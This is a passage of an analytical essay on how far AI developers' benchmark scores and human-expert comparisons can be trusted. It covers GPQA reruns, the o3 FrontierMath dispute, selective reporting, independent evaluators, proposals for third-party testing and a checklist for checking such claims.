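Six of the eight developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, but none of the differences is statistically significant (the lowest p-value is 0.32). Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The average difference is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 and a 95% interval from roughly −1 to +2.5 points, so the results are consistent with no exaggeration or with an average exaggeration of two points.

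For a single model, the test is much weaker. With a standard error of 2.6 points, it flags a reported score only if the score is about five points off. If a developer had inflated its score by three points, the test would have detected it only about one time in five. Epoch AI also found no evidence that developers had reported majority votes as ordinary scores, but voting raised o1's score on this benchmark by less than a point, which is too small a change for a test like this to detect.

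Mistral published no GPQA score for the model, so the Mistral figure is a third party's result that the company had endorsed and Epoch AI used instead. This row also lowers the average more than any other. Without it, six of the seven reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, by 1.1 points on average.

A more sensitive test of the same data estimates the standard error from the spread of the differences themselves. Most of Epoch AI's standard error comes from the choice of questions, but the developers used the same 198 questions, so this error largely cancels out when the scores are compared. The differences in the table do vary less than the standard errors suggest. The seven remaining differences average 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.4, so the average is significantly different from zero (p is about 0.02).

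The result is fragile because it rests on only seven models. The 74.9% listed for Claude Opus 4.1 is identical to the score Anthropic published for the earlier Claude Opus 4 without extended thinking, so it may belong to the wrong model. If that row is also dropped, the average gap stays at about one point but is no longer statistically significant. My best reading is that developers' GPQA scores are about one point too high, or two questions out of 198.

 

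An excess of that size would matter for o4-mini, which outscored GPQA's validators by only 0.2 points, but it hardly affects GPT-6 Astra's 15-point lead over them.

The check also omits the clearest known disagreement on this benchmark, the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Epoch AI included only each developer's best model. Epoch AI's own runs are an imperfect standard too, since another outside rerun of GPT-5 scored 81.9%, almost three points lower than Epoch AI's.

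### Results that companies leave out

Developers have little choice about reporting GPQA Diamond, because the test is simple to run and so many companies report it that a missing score would attract attention. Most benchmarks are less widely used. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks in 11 developers' announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

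A company that chooses which of its many test results to publish can report a lead that is due only to chance. Suppose a model is exactly as good as human experts on 20 benchmarks, and the measured gap on each has a standard error of four points. If the company publishes only the five best results, the model will seem to lead by about five points on average, even though every published number is a real measurement.

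The study can't show how often this happens, because outsiders can't see scores that a company measured but left out. The variety also has innocent causes, since a model built for images needs different tests from one built for programming, and developers have to replace saturated benchmarks. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements and excluded model cards, the technical documents in which companies often publish further results. Their figures are therefore good evidence that readers often can't compare models across companies, but only indirect evidence that companies hide poor scores.

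For 36 of the 231 benchmarks, a company that reported its own model's score had also helped create the benchmark, and more than half of these 36 dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. Published criticism seems to have little effect on which benchmarks companies choose. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse reported the errors in the exam's chemistry and biology answers.

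Developers can also select among results within one benchmark. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's scores as "the maximum at any effort" when it announced the model in September 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Taking the maximum inflates a score slightly even if every run is sound. If a model does equally well at four effort levels and its score varies by about two points from run to run, the highest of the four scores will be about two points too high.

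Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several numbers had changed within hours. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, the score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. This part of the benchmark has only 41 private problems, so the score moved by just a few correct answers, from 36 to 32 to 34.

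OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. Not all the changes favoured Astra, since two Anthropic models gained on a healthcare test. Outsiders also can't check some of the numbers, which is a more lasting problem. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of items in the test of false statements. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is larger than chance would explain.

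Even a score confirmed by an outside tester can depend heavily on the settings chosen. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold but 63% with the benchmark's standard one. OpenAI's announcement lists 99.99%, which is close to the Foundation's higher result, but a reader who saw only that figure wouldn't know that the score was 37 points lower with the standard scaffold.

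### The o3 and o3-mini scores on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's score concerns OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. OpenAI presented the model in December 2024, four months before releasing it. A BusinessGhana report quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that all available models scored below 2%, while o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing for each answer. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%.

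A similar gap had already appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported in its release post that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, with high reasoning effort and a tool for running Python code, while Epoch AI measured 11%.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, explained in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI had published two very different scores for each model:

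| Model | OpenAI's lower score | OpenAI's higher score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 10% | over 25% | about 10% |
| o3-mini | 10% or less | over 32% | 11% |

Epoch AI's results match the lower scores but not the higher ones. The differences are far too large to be due to chance, and there are several possible explanations.

OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation that the o3 it released was not the model it had shown in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version scored 76% to 88% on ARC-AGI-1, while the released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Some of the drop may be due to training data, because OpenAI said the earlier model had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The change of model helps explain o3's lower scores, but it is a weaker explanation for o3-mini, because OpenAI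 published o3-mini's 32% score in the post that released the model.

Developer-reported scores can come from runs that used more computing than the public can get. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 doesn't offer as much computing as was used in December. Glazer read o3-mini's reasoning from the high-scoring run and described it as extremely long, with the model catching many of its own errors and starting again. Glazer was fairly sure that no member of the public could get the same performance from o3-mini.

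Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that runs around the model. The Python tool alone probably doesn't explain the difference in scores, because Epoch AI's setup also lets models run Python.

Epoch AI tested o3 on 290 problems, and OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. This difference can't explain the whole gap between the scores they reported. A model that solved 25% of 180 problems solved 45 of them. If all 180 were still in the larger set, those 45 alone would give it a score of more than 15%, even if it failed every new problem.

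OpenAI's higher scores probably came mainly from more computing for o3-mini, and from both more computing and a different model for o3. This means that the scores describe systems customers couldn't use, though they may well have been correct for those systems.

The discrepancy matters for comparisons with people. Epoch AI later estimated a human baseline of 30% to 50% for the full benchmark, although there are good reasons to doubt that range. o3-mini had reached that range according to OpenAI's figure, but was far below it according to Epoch AI's.

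The high scores also misled specialists. After hearing about the 25%, Glazer expected o3 to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's author, a former silver medallist, then tried o3-mini through the ordinary chat interface, mostly on problems from a Hungarian high-school competition. It did somewhat worse than the author had in ninth grade, and the author knew of no recent Olympiad problem it could solve. The author thought the kind of problem mattered more than the settings, since Olympiad problems require proofs rather than the number or similar answer that FrontierMath requires.

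The gap between companies' internal systems and their public models persisted after o3. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a pilot of First Proof, a test that uses problems from their own research. Scientific American reports that the companies' internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models, and that outsiders could see little of how those internal efforts worked. The organizers set stricter rules for the next round, and OpenAI was the only company that agreed to them.

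### OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems

OpenAI's high scores on FrontierMath drew extra suspicion because the company had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions for all of them except a held-out set. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it can't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

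Few people knew of OpenAI's involvement when Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Epoch AI's contract barred it from publicly naming OpenAI without the company's permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI in its paper but didn't say who owned the problems or who could see them.

In January 2025 a contractor complained in the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the secrecy had been a mistake and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material.

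The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Several people on LessWrong raised the subtler worry that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. If a team tests 20 versions of a model on the problems and keeps developing the one that scores best, it is fitting its model to the benchmark even though the model is never trained on the solutions.

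A held-out set is the usual safeguard, but accounts of this one differed. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, while Glazer wrote that Epoch AI was still developing it and "can't vouch for" OpenAI's result until Epoch had run its own test. Epoch AI later clarified that it was still finalizing the set's 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too, and would receive the problem statements but not the solutions.

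The economist Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a proper test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. This is a fair criticism, since a company with the problem statements but not the solutions could still pay mathematicians to solve them, though that would be slow and expensive.

The terms were clearer by 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see at that time and compares how GPT-5.4 Pro did on each part:

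| Part of the benchmark | Problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Score where OpenAI has the solution | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (main set) | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

For the hardest problems, Epoch AI has now withheld the statements as well, which answers Romer's objection for that part. Epoch AI reports that neither difference in scores is statistically significant. For the main set, however, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −4 to +25 points, which doesn't rule out a sizeable advantage from having the solutions.

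On the hardest problems, OpenAI's models have repeatedly done better on those the company had no access to. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were held out from OpenAI, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed the same pattern. These results are not independent evidence, because the same 20 problems were held out each time and may be easier than the rest. Running a rival's model on both the held-out problems and the ones OpenAI had access to would help show whether they are, since no other company has had access to either group.

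The low scores from Epoch AI's tests are better evidence that o3 and o3-mini had not memorized the answers. Both models solved about one in ten of the test problems, most of which OpenAI had. A model that had learned the solutions would probably have done much better with any scaffold. The scores don't rule out the subtler kind of fitting, or the possibility that only the December version of o3 was trained on the problems.

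OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath after the corrections of June 2026. On the *FrontierMath* page for its newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI instead offers paid access to the programs that check solutions, and promises to grant it uniformly and never exclusively to one company.

### Human scores that developers produce

Outsiders can rerun a company's model, but they can rarely repeat its test of human experts. Epoch AI needed only access to GPT-5 and the 198 questions to check OpenAI's score. Nobody can repeat OpenAI's test of PhDs, because the company published too little about it.

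When models are compared with human experts, the human scores are less certain than the model scores. On GPQA Diamond, each model's developer-reported score in Epoch AI's table differs from its rerun score by less than three points, but the expert scores quoted alongside them range from 65% to 81.2%.

The published cases are too few to show a general bias for or against the human experts, but some evidence suggests that companies don't always choose weak ones. OpenAI's PhDs scored higher than the experts who answered the full GPQA set, and GDPval's design gives its professionals some advantages. Microsoft's follow-up study relaxed the limits on physicians and reported a smaller lead for the AI.

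Companies also have experts judge their models' answers. In its o3-mini post, OpenAI states that outside experts preferred o3-mini's answers to those of the older o1-mini 56% of the time and saw 39% fewer major errors on difficult questions. OpenAI doesn't give the number of comparisons. A 56% preference could easily be chance in 100 comparisons, but in 1,000 it would be clear evidence of a small improvement.

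### One measurement with many citations

OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 spread quickly. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* gave it as 25.2% and warned that it came from OpenAI's internal tests. *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics*, from the software research company Galois, called the 25% the most significant result of the announcement and a sign that AI mathematics was improving very rapidly. A web page titled *OpenAI o3* lists 25.2% without mentioning Epoch AI's later result. It also describes the benchmark as "unsolved problems", although the people who wrote the problems know the answers.

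All of these pages depend on one set of runs inside OpenAI. A reader who found ten pages with 25% and one with 10% might think the evidence favoured the higher figure ten to one, when there were only two measurements. Chen mentioned the aggressive computing settings in the same sentence as the score, but people who repeated the score usually left them out. People may even credit a figure to a more respectable source, as they did when they began attributing OpenAI's 69.7% for PhDs to GPQA's makers.

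Independent results are copied in the same way. Our World in Data's FrontierMath chart uses Epoch AI's measurements, so it doesn't independently confirm them. But the chart names Epoch AI as its source, which lets readers see that both report the same measurements, and it repeats the note about OpenAI's funding.

A score on an independent evaluator's site may not be an independent measurement either. Epoch AI's benchmarking hub combines results from its own runs with those from outside leaderboards and other sources, and labels where each came from. Company announcements also mix sources. According to Forlini, OpenAI usually takes the rivals' scores in its tables from published leaderboards.

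### The case for trusting developers

Developers have reason to report scores accurately, because anyone can test a model once it is public, and a false score can embarrass the company within days. Glazer believed OpenAI's 25% was legitimate partly because the company had no incentive to lie about its internal results.

This protection is limited, as Meta's Llama 4 shows. In 2025 Meta promoted scores from a different version of the model from the one it released. Others noticed within weeks, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results had been "fudged". Yet when Epoch AI checked the GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick, it found no significant difference. A company's good record on GPQA is therefore only limited support for its other scores.

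Many developers also disclose more than their critics suggest. The o3-mini post gives three SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model at high effort: 39% with a public scaffold, 49% in the main chart and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. A careful reader could have seen from these scores that the setup made a large difference. The post also describes the 32% score on FrontierMath as provisional.

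The strongest argument for developers' scores is that companies know best how to run their own models. Hosting errors and unsuitable scaffolds can lower the scores that outside evaluators measure. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified just from using its newer interface.

When ARC Prize tested o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI-1, the model returned answers for only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but the tasks it finished first tended to be easier, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. The outside testers therefore had no usable score for the model's strongest setting, which OpenAI was much better able to measure.

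A low score from outside testers can be as misleading as a high one from the developer. When the two disagree, the developer's score usually better reflects what the model can do under the best conditions, while the outside score is usually closer to what a customer will get. Anyone who claims that a model beats human experts should specify which kind of performance they mean.

A developer and an outside evaluator can also divide the work. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* includes 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI, its developer, carried out and Epoch AI graded. This arrangement uses the developer's knowledge of its own system without letting it grade the results, although OpenAI still controlled the settings.

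## Who can produce independent figures, and how to check a claim

Anyone with access to a model can test it, but few organizations test many models in the same way and publish the results. Those that do so for reasoning benchmarks include Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and MathArena. All of them depend on others for money, questions or access to the models.

### Who reruns the models

Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and a few other benchmarks itself. For tests that would cost too much to run, it uses scores from other sources. Grants and donations pay for most of the work, but some benchmarks have their own sponsors. OpenAI, for example, sponsored FrontierMath. Epoch AI can test only models it has access to, so it has no results of its own for systems that a company uses only internally.

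Epoch AI's own runs are unusually easy to check. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a public log with the prompt, the model's answer and the mark for each question, but for FrontierMath the log covers only the few public problems. A reader who doubts a GPQA score can look through the log for answers that the software misread.

Artificial Analysis also measures GPQA Diamond scores itself, along with each model's cost and time per task. Many of its other tests are its own versions of benchmarks from companies such as OpenAI, IBM and Cognition. It built the latest version of a legal test with Harvey, the AI company that supplied the tasks. So it controls how the models run but often relies on AI companies for the questions. Vals AI runs models itself too. Both are businesses, so before relying on their rankings, it's worth checking whether the developers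 they rank are also customers.

*MathArena* (2025) describes a project that avoids leaked questions by testing the leading models on new mathematics contests as soon as possible after they take place. Each model gets four attempts per question, with the settings its developer recommends. The project's team also found strong signs that questions from the 2024 AIME had leaked into the training data of most leading models. OpenAI had used that exam to rank o1 among the top 500 American students, but the finding doesn't show that o1 itself had seen the questions.

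Governments play a less visible part. The UK government publishes Inspect, the free software Epoch AI uses to run its tests, and the US agency NIST has analysed 22 models' results on GPQA Diamond. Developers may also submit a model to the US government for testing up to 30 days before release, on terms that include confidentiality, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). Confidential tests can inform officials, but they don't give anyone else a score to compare with the developer's.

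Even a public model can be hard to test. When Claude Fable 5's filters passed a task to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the answer didn't show that the model had changed. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators had to search separate log entries to find out which model had answered. They couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

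### Why the human score usually stays unchecked

These organizations mostly retest models, not people. Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval replaces the win-or-tie rate against professionals with an Elo rating, a ranking method borrowed from chess, so its headline figure no longer compares models with experts.

Collecting answers from human experts can cost much more than testing models. MathArena's team tested 30 models on 149 problems for about $2,000 in fees. If a specialist needs half an hour for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, one set of answers takes about 100 hours. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that set would cost about $10,000. A useful study would need several sets.

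MathArena is a partial exception, because contests supply new human scores every year. The table compares three models from 2025 with the top 1% of contestants on the AIME and two university-run contests:

| Contest | Top 1% of contestants | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| HMMT | 66.8% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SMT | 77.0% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 84.9% |

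People and models faced the same new questions, which is rare. The comparison slightly favours people, since contestants reach the top 1% partly through luck with that day's questions. But the margins are small, and o3's lead on the AIME is worth about one and a half of the 30 questions. The contestants are also students, so the table doesn't compare the models with professional mathematicians. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where human graders marked full proofs, the best models of the time scored below 25%.

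Researchers have occasionally retested experts as well. OpenAI's test of PhDs on GPQA Diamond in effect remeasured an older baseline, and Microsoft repeated its test of physicians under looser rules. But in both cases the company running the test also had an AI system in the comparison.

### A proposal for third parties to run release benchmarks

In 2026, the researcher who wrote OpenAI's post dropping SWE-bench Verified proposed that outside organizations run all the benchmarks that appear in release posts and system cards. The researcher argued that developers change their methods so often between releases that their scores are rarely comparable.

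Under this plan, a developer would give the tester access to a nearly final version of the model at least a week before release and name the benchmarks it wanted run. The tester would run them by a standard method and publish the results on launch day. If the developer preferred its own scaffold, the tester would run the model both ways and report both scores. The testers would be non-profits, perhaps with one for programming and another for biology. They would get money from companies, governments and donors without depending on any single funder, and no AI company would have a board seat.

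The proposal draws on two precedents. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers complained at first that no car could earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later. Manufacturers now take part voluntarily because good ratings increase sales. In finance, the United States introduced common accounting rules after the Great Depression, and in 2002, after further scandals, it created a board to oversee auditors.

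Crash testing is a better analogy than financial auditing because crash testers do the measuring themselves, while auditors mostly check accounts that the company has prepared. Euro NCAP also updates its tests and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. Doing the same for AI results would prevent many of the misleading trends that readers now infer from release posts.

### Objections to the proposal

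The cost of retesting a model depends heavily on the benchmark. Running o3 once through a MathArena contest cost about $16 on average, while the software vendor Beam AI reports that GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost tens of thousands of dollars. Cost is therefore only a small obstacle to retesting exam-style scores, but a serious one for long tasks that need an elaborate scaffold.

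Developers may not want to share a model before its release, for fear of leaks. The American framework already provides for access up to 30 days ahead, so a week isn't an extreme demand. It is harder to make sure that the tested model is the one customers get, as the cases of o3 and Llama 4 show. The proposal acknowledges this difficulty. The tester could partly address it by repeating a sample of the questions on the public model and publishing any difference.

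A standard scaffold can also make a model look weaker than it is, as with Astra's 63% on ARC-AGI-3. Publishing scores from both a standard and an adapted scaffold addresses this problem well, because readers learn more from the two scores than from either alone.

Funding is harder to deal with, because having many funders protects a tester from any one company but not from the interest AI developers share in tests that make the whole industry look capable. Independence from the companies doesn't guarantee trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Public logs like Epoch AI's are probably a better safeguard than any funding rule, because a sceptic can check the answers without trusting the tester.

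Developers may also refuse, since they benefit when nobody can compare their scores. According to the proposal, once one company joins, the others that refuse will stand out. Its other suggestion, that governments and large businesses require outside scores before they sign a contract, seems more likely to work.

Even if every developer joined, the plan would test only the models, not the experts they are compared with. The same testers could recruit experts too. Each new model would need testing, but one well-run panel of specialists could serve as the baseline for all of them, so the panel's cost per comparison would fall over time.

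### What the auditors of late 2026 will check

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors, but to assess their risk controls rather than to produce independent performance figures. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: the company controls the risks of its models, an internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

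The companies later agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Benchmark scores appear in neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor the White House's wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording gives the auditor's purpose as "to monitor model safety". The accord calls for companies to monitor what their models can do in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so an auditor may well examine some capability tests. But an auditor could approve all of a company's controls without checking the company's GPQA score or asking how it recruited its experts.

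State laws have a similar focus. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares third-party auditors, who verify safety protocols and legal compliance, to accounting firms.

Auditors may need rules too. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Both writers work in the industry and could gain from stricter rules, but the worry is reasonable when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

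A proposed industry standards body would come closer to providing independent scores. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the American securities industry's self-regulatory body.

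### Seven steps for checking a claim

Until outsiders routinely measure both sides, readers have to check comparisons for themselves.

1. Find the first source. Follow the citations back to whoever ran the test, separately for the model and for the experts. Then look for corrections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log which shows that OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, 19 days after publication because of a faulty configuration.
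2. Identify the people. Look for their number, their qualifications and whether they worked in their own field. If nobody took the test, the baseline is an estimate.
3. Compare the conditions. List the time, tools, reference material and practice each side had, and note which side each difference favours.
4. Find out how many answers became one number, and whether the model's score was calculated in the same way.
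5. Check the model's settings, including its exact version, reasoning effort, scaffold and number of attempts. Ask whether a customer could use the same ones.
6. Estimate the error. For a quick check, divide 140 by the square root of the number of questions. A lead smaller than the result, in percentage points, could easily be chance. The limit is about 10 points for 198 questions and 4.4 for 1,000. It is higher if only a few experts took part, and lower if the model and the experts tend to miss the same questions.
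7. Consider the interests. Find out who chose the questions, the experts and the results to publish, and whether the opposite result would also have appeared.

### Anthropic's comparison with rare experts

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model falls short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent" in chemical and biological weapons work. Anthropic regards such talent as the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

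The first source is Anthropic. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, discusses the same judgement, so it isn't a second measurement. It reports a consensus that the model could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some assessors rated the model a "knowledgeable specialist", but none rated it a "world-leading expert".

Those labels change what steps two to four can establish. "Expert" in this comparison is a level on a rating scale, and assessors can assign it without any specialist attempting the same work. To interpret the rating, a reader needs to know how many assessors there were, what fields they work in and how many chose each level. Ideally, the assessors would also have rated specialists' work without knowing who produced it.

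The judgement is about Mythos 5.1, while Anthropic applied its biological safeguards to Fable 5.1. Similar filters on Fable 5 blocked many biology questions, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the test on the filtered model. No standard error can be calculated, but Anthropic says it holds the judgement "with some uncertainty".

A developer normally gains when its model appears to match experts, but here that finding would have put the model in a more dangerous category and probably required stricter safeguards. Anthropic therefore had a reason to find the model weaker than experts. The judgement may still be right, and the gaps the assessors saw are evidence for it. The claim is best read as an informed opinion that the model still makes important mistakes, not as a measurement of how far it is below an expert.

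### A numerical claim about human parity

The steps are more decisive when numbers support a claim. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, "effectively reaching human parity". The ARC Prize Foundation made the measurement, so the figure has a source outside OpenAI.

The human players were first-timers from the general public, so this isn't a comparison with experts. The baseline also leaves out anyone who gave up and rounds towards the slower player. If only two people finished a level, Astra only had to beat the slower one.

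The statement leaves out which scaffold was used, but readers can infer it from the scoring rule. A model gets at least full marks for any level on which it beats the baseline. Astra scored 63% in the standard run. If it had beaten the baseline on 96% of levels in that run, the other 4% would have to carry more than a third of the total weight. The 96% almost certainly comes from the more expensive run, in which the scaffold preserved Astra's reasoning between turns, according to Beam AI.

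It would be more accurate to say that Astra, with a costly scaffold, finished nearly every level in fewer moves than a typical successful first-time player. That is still far better than any model managed in March 2026.
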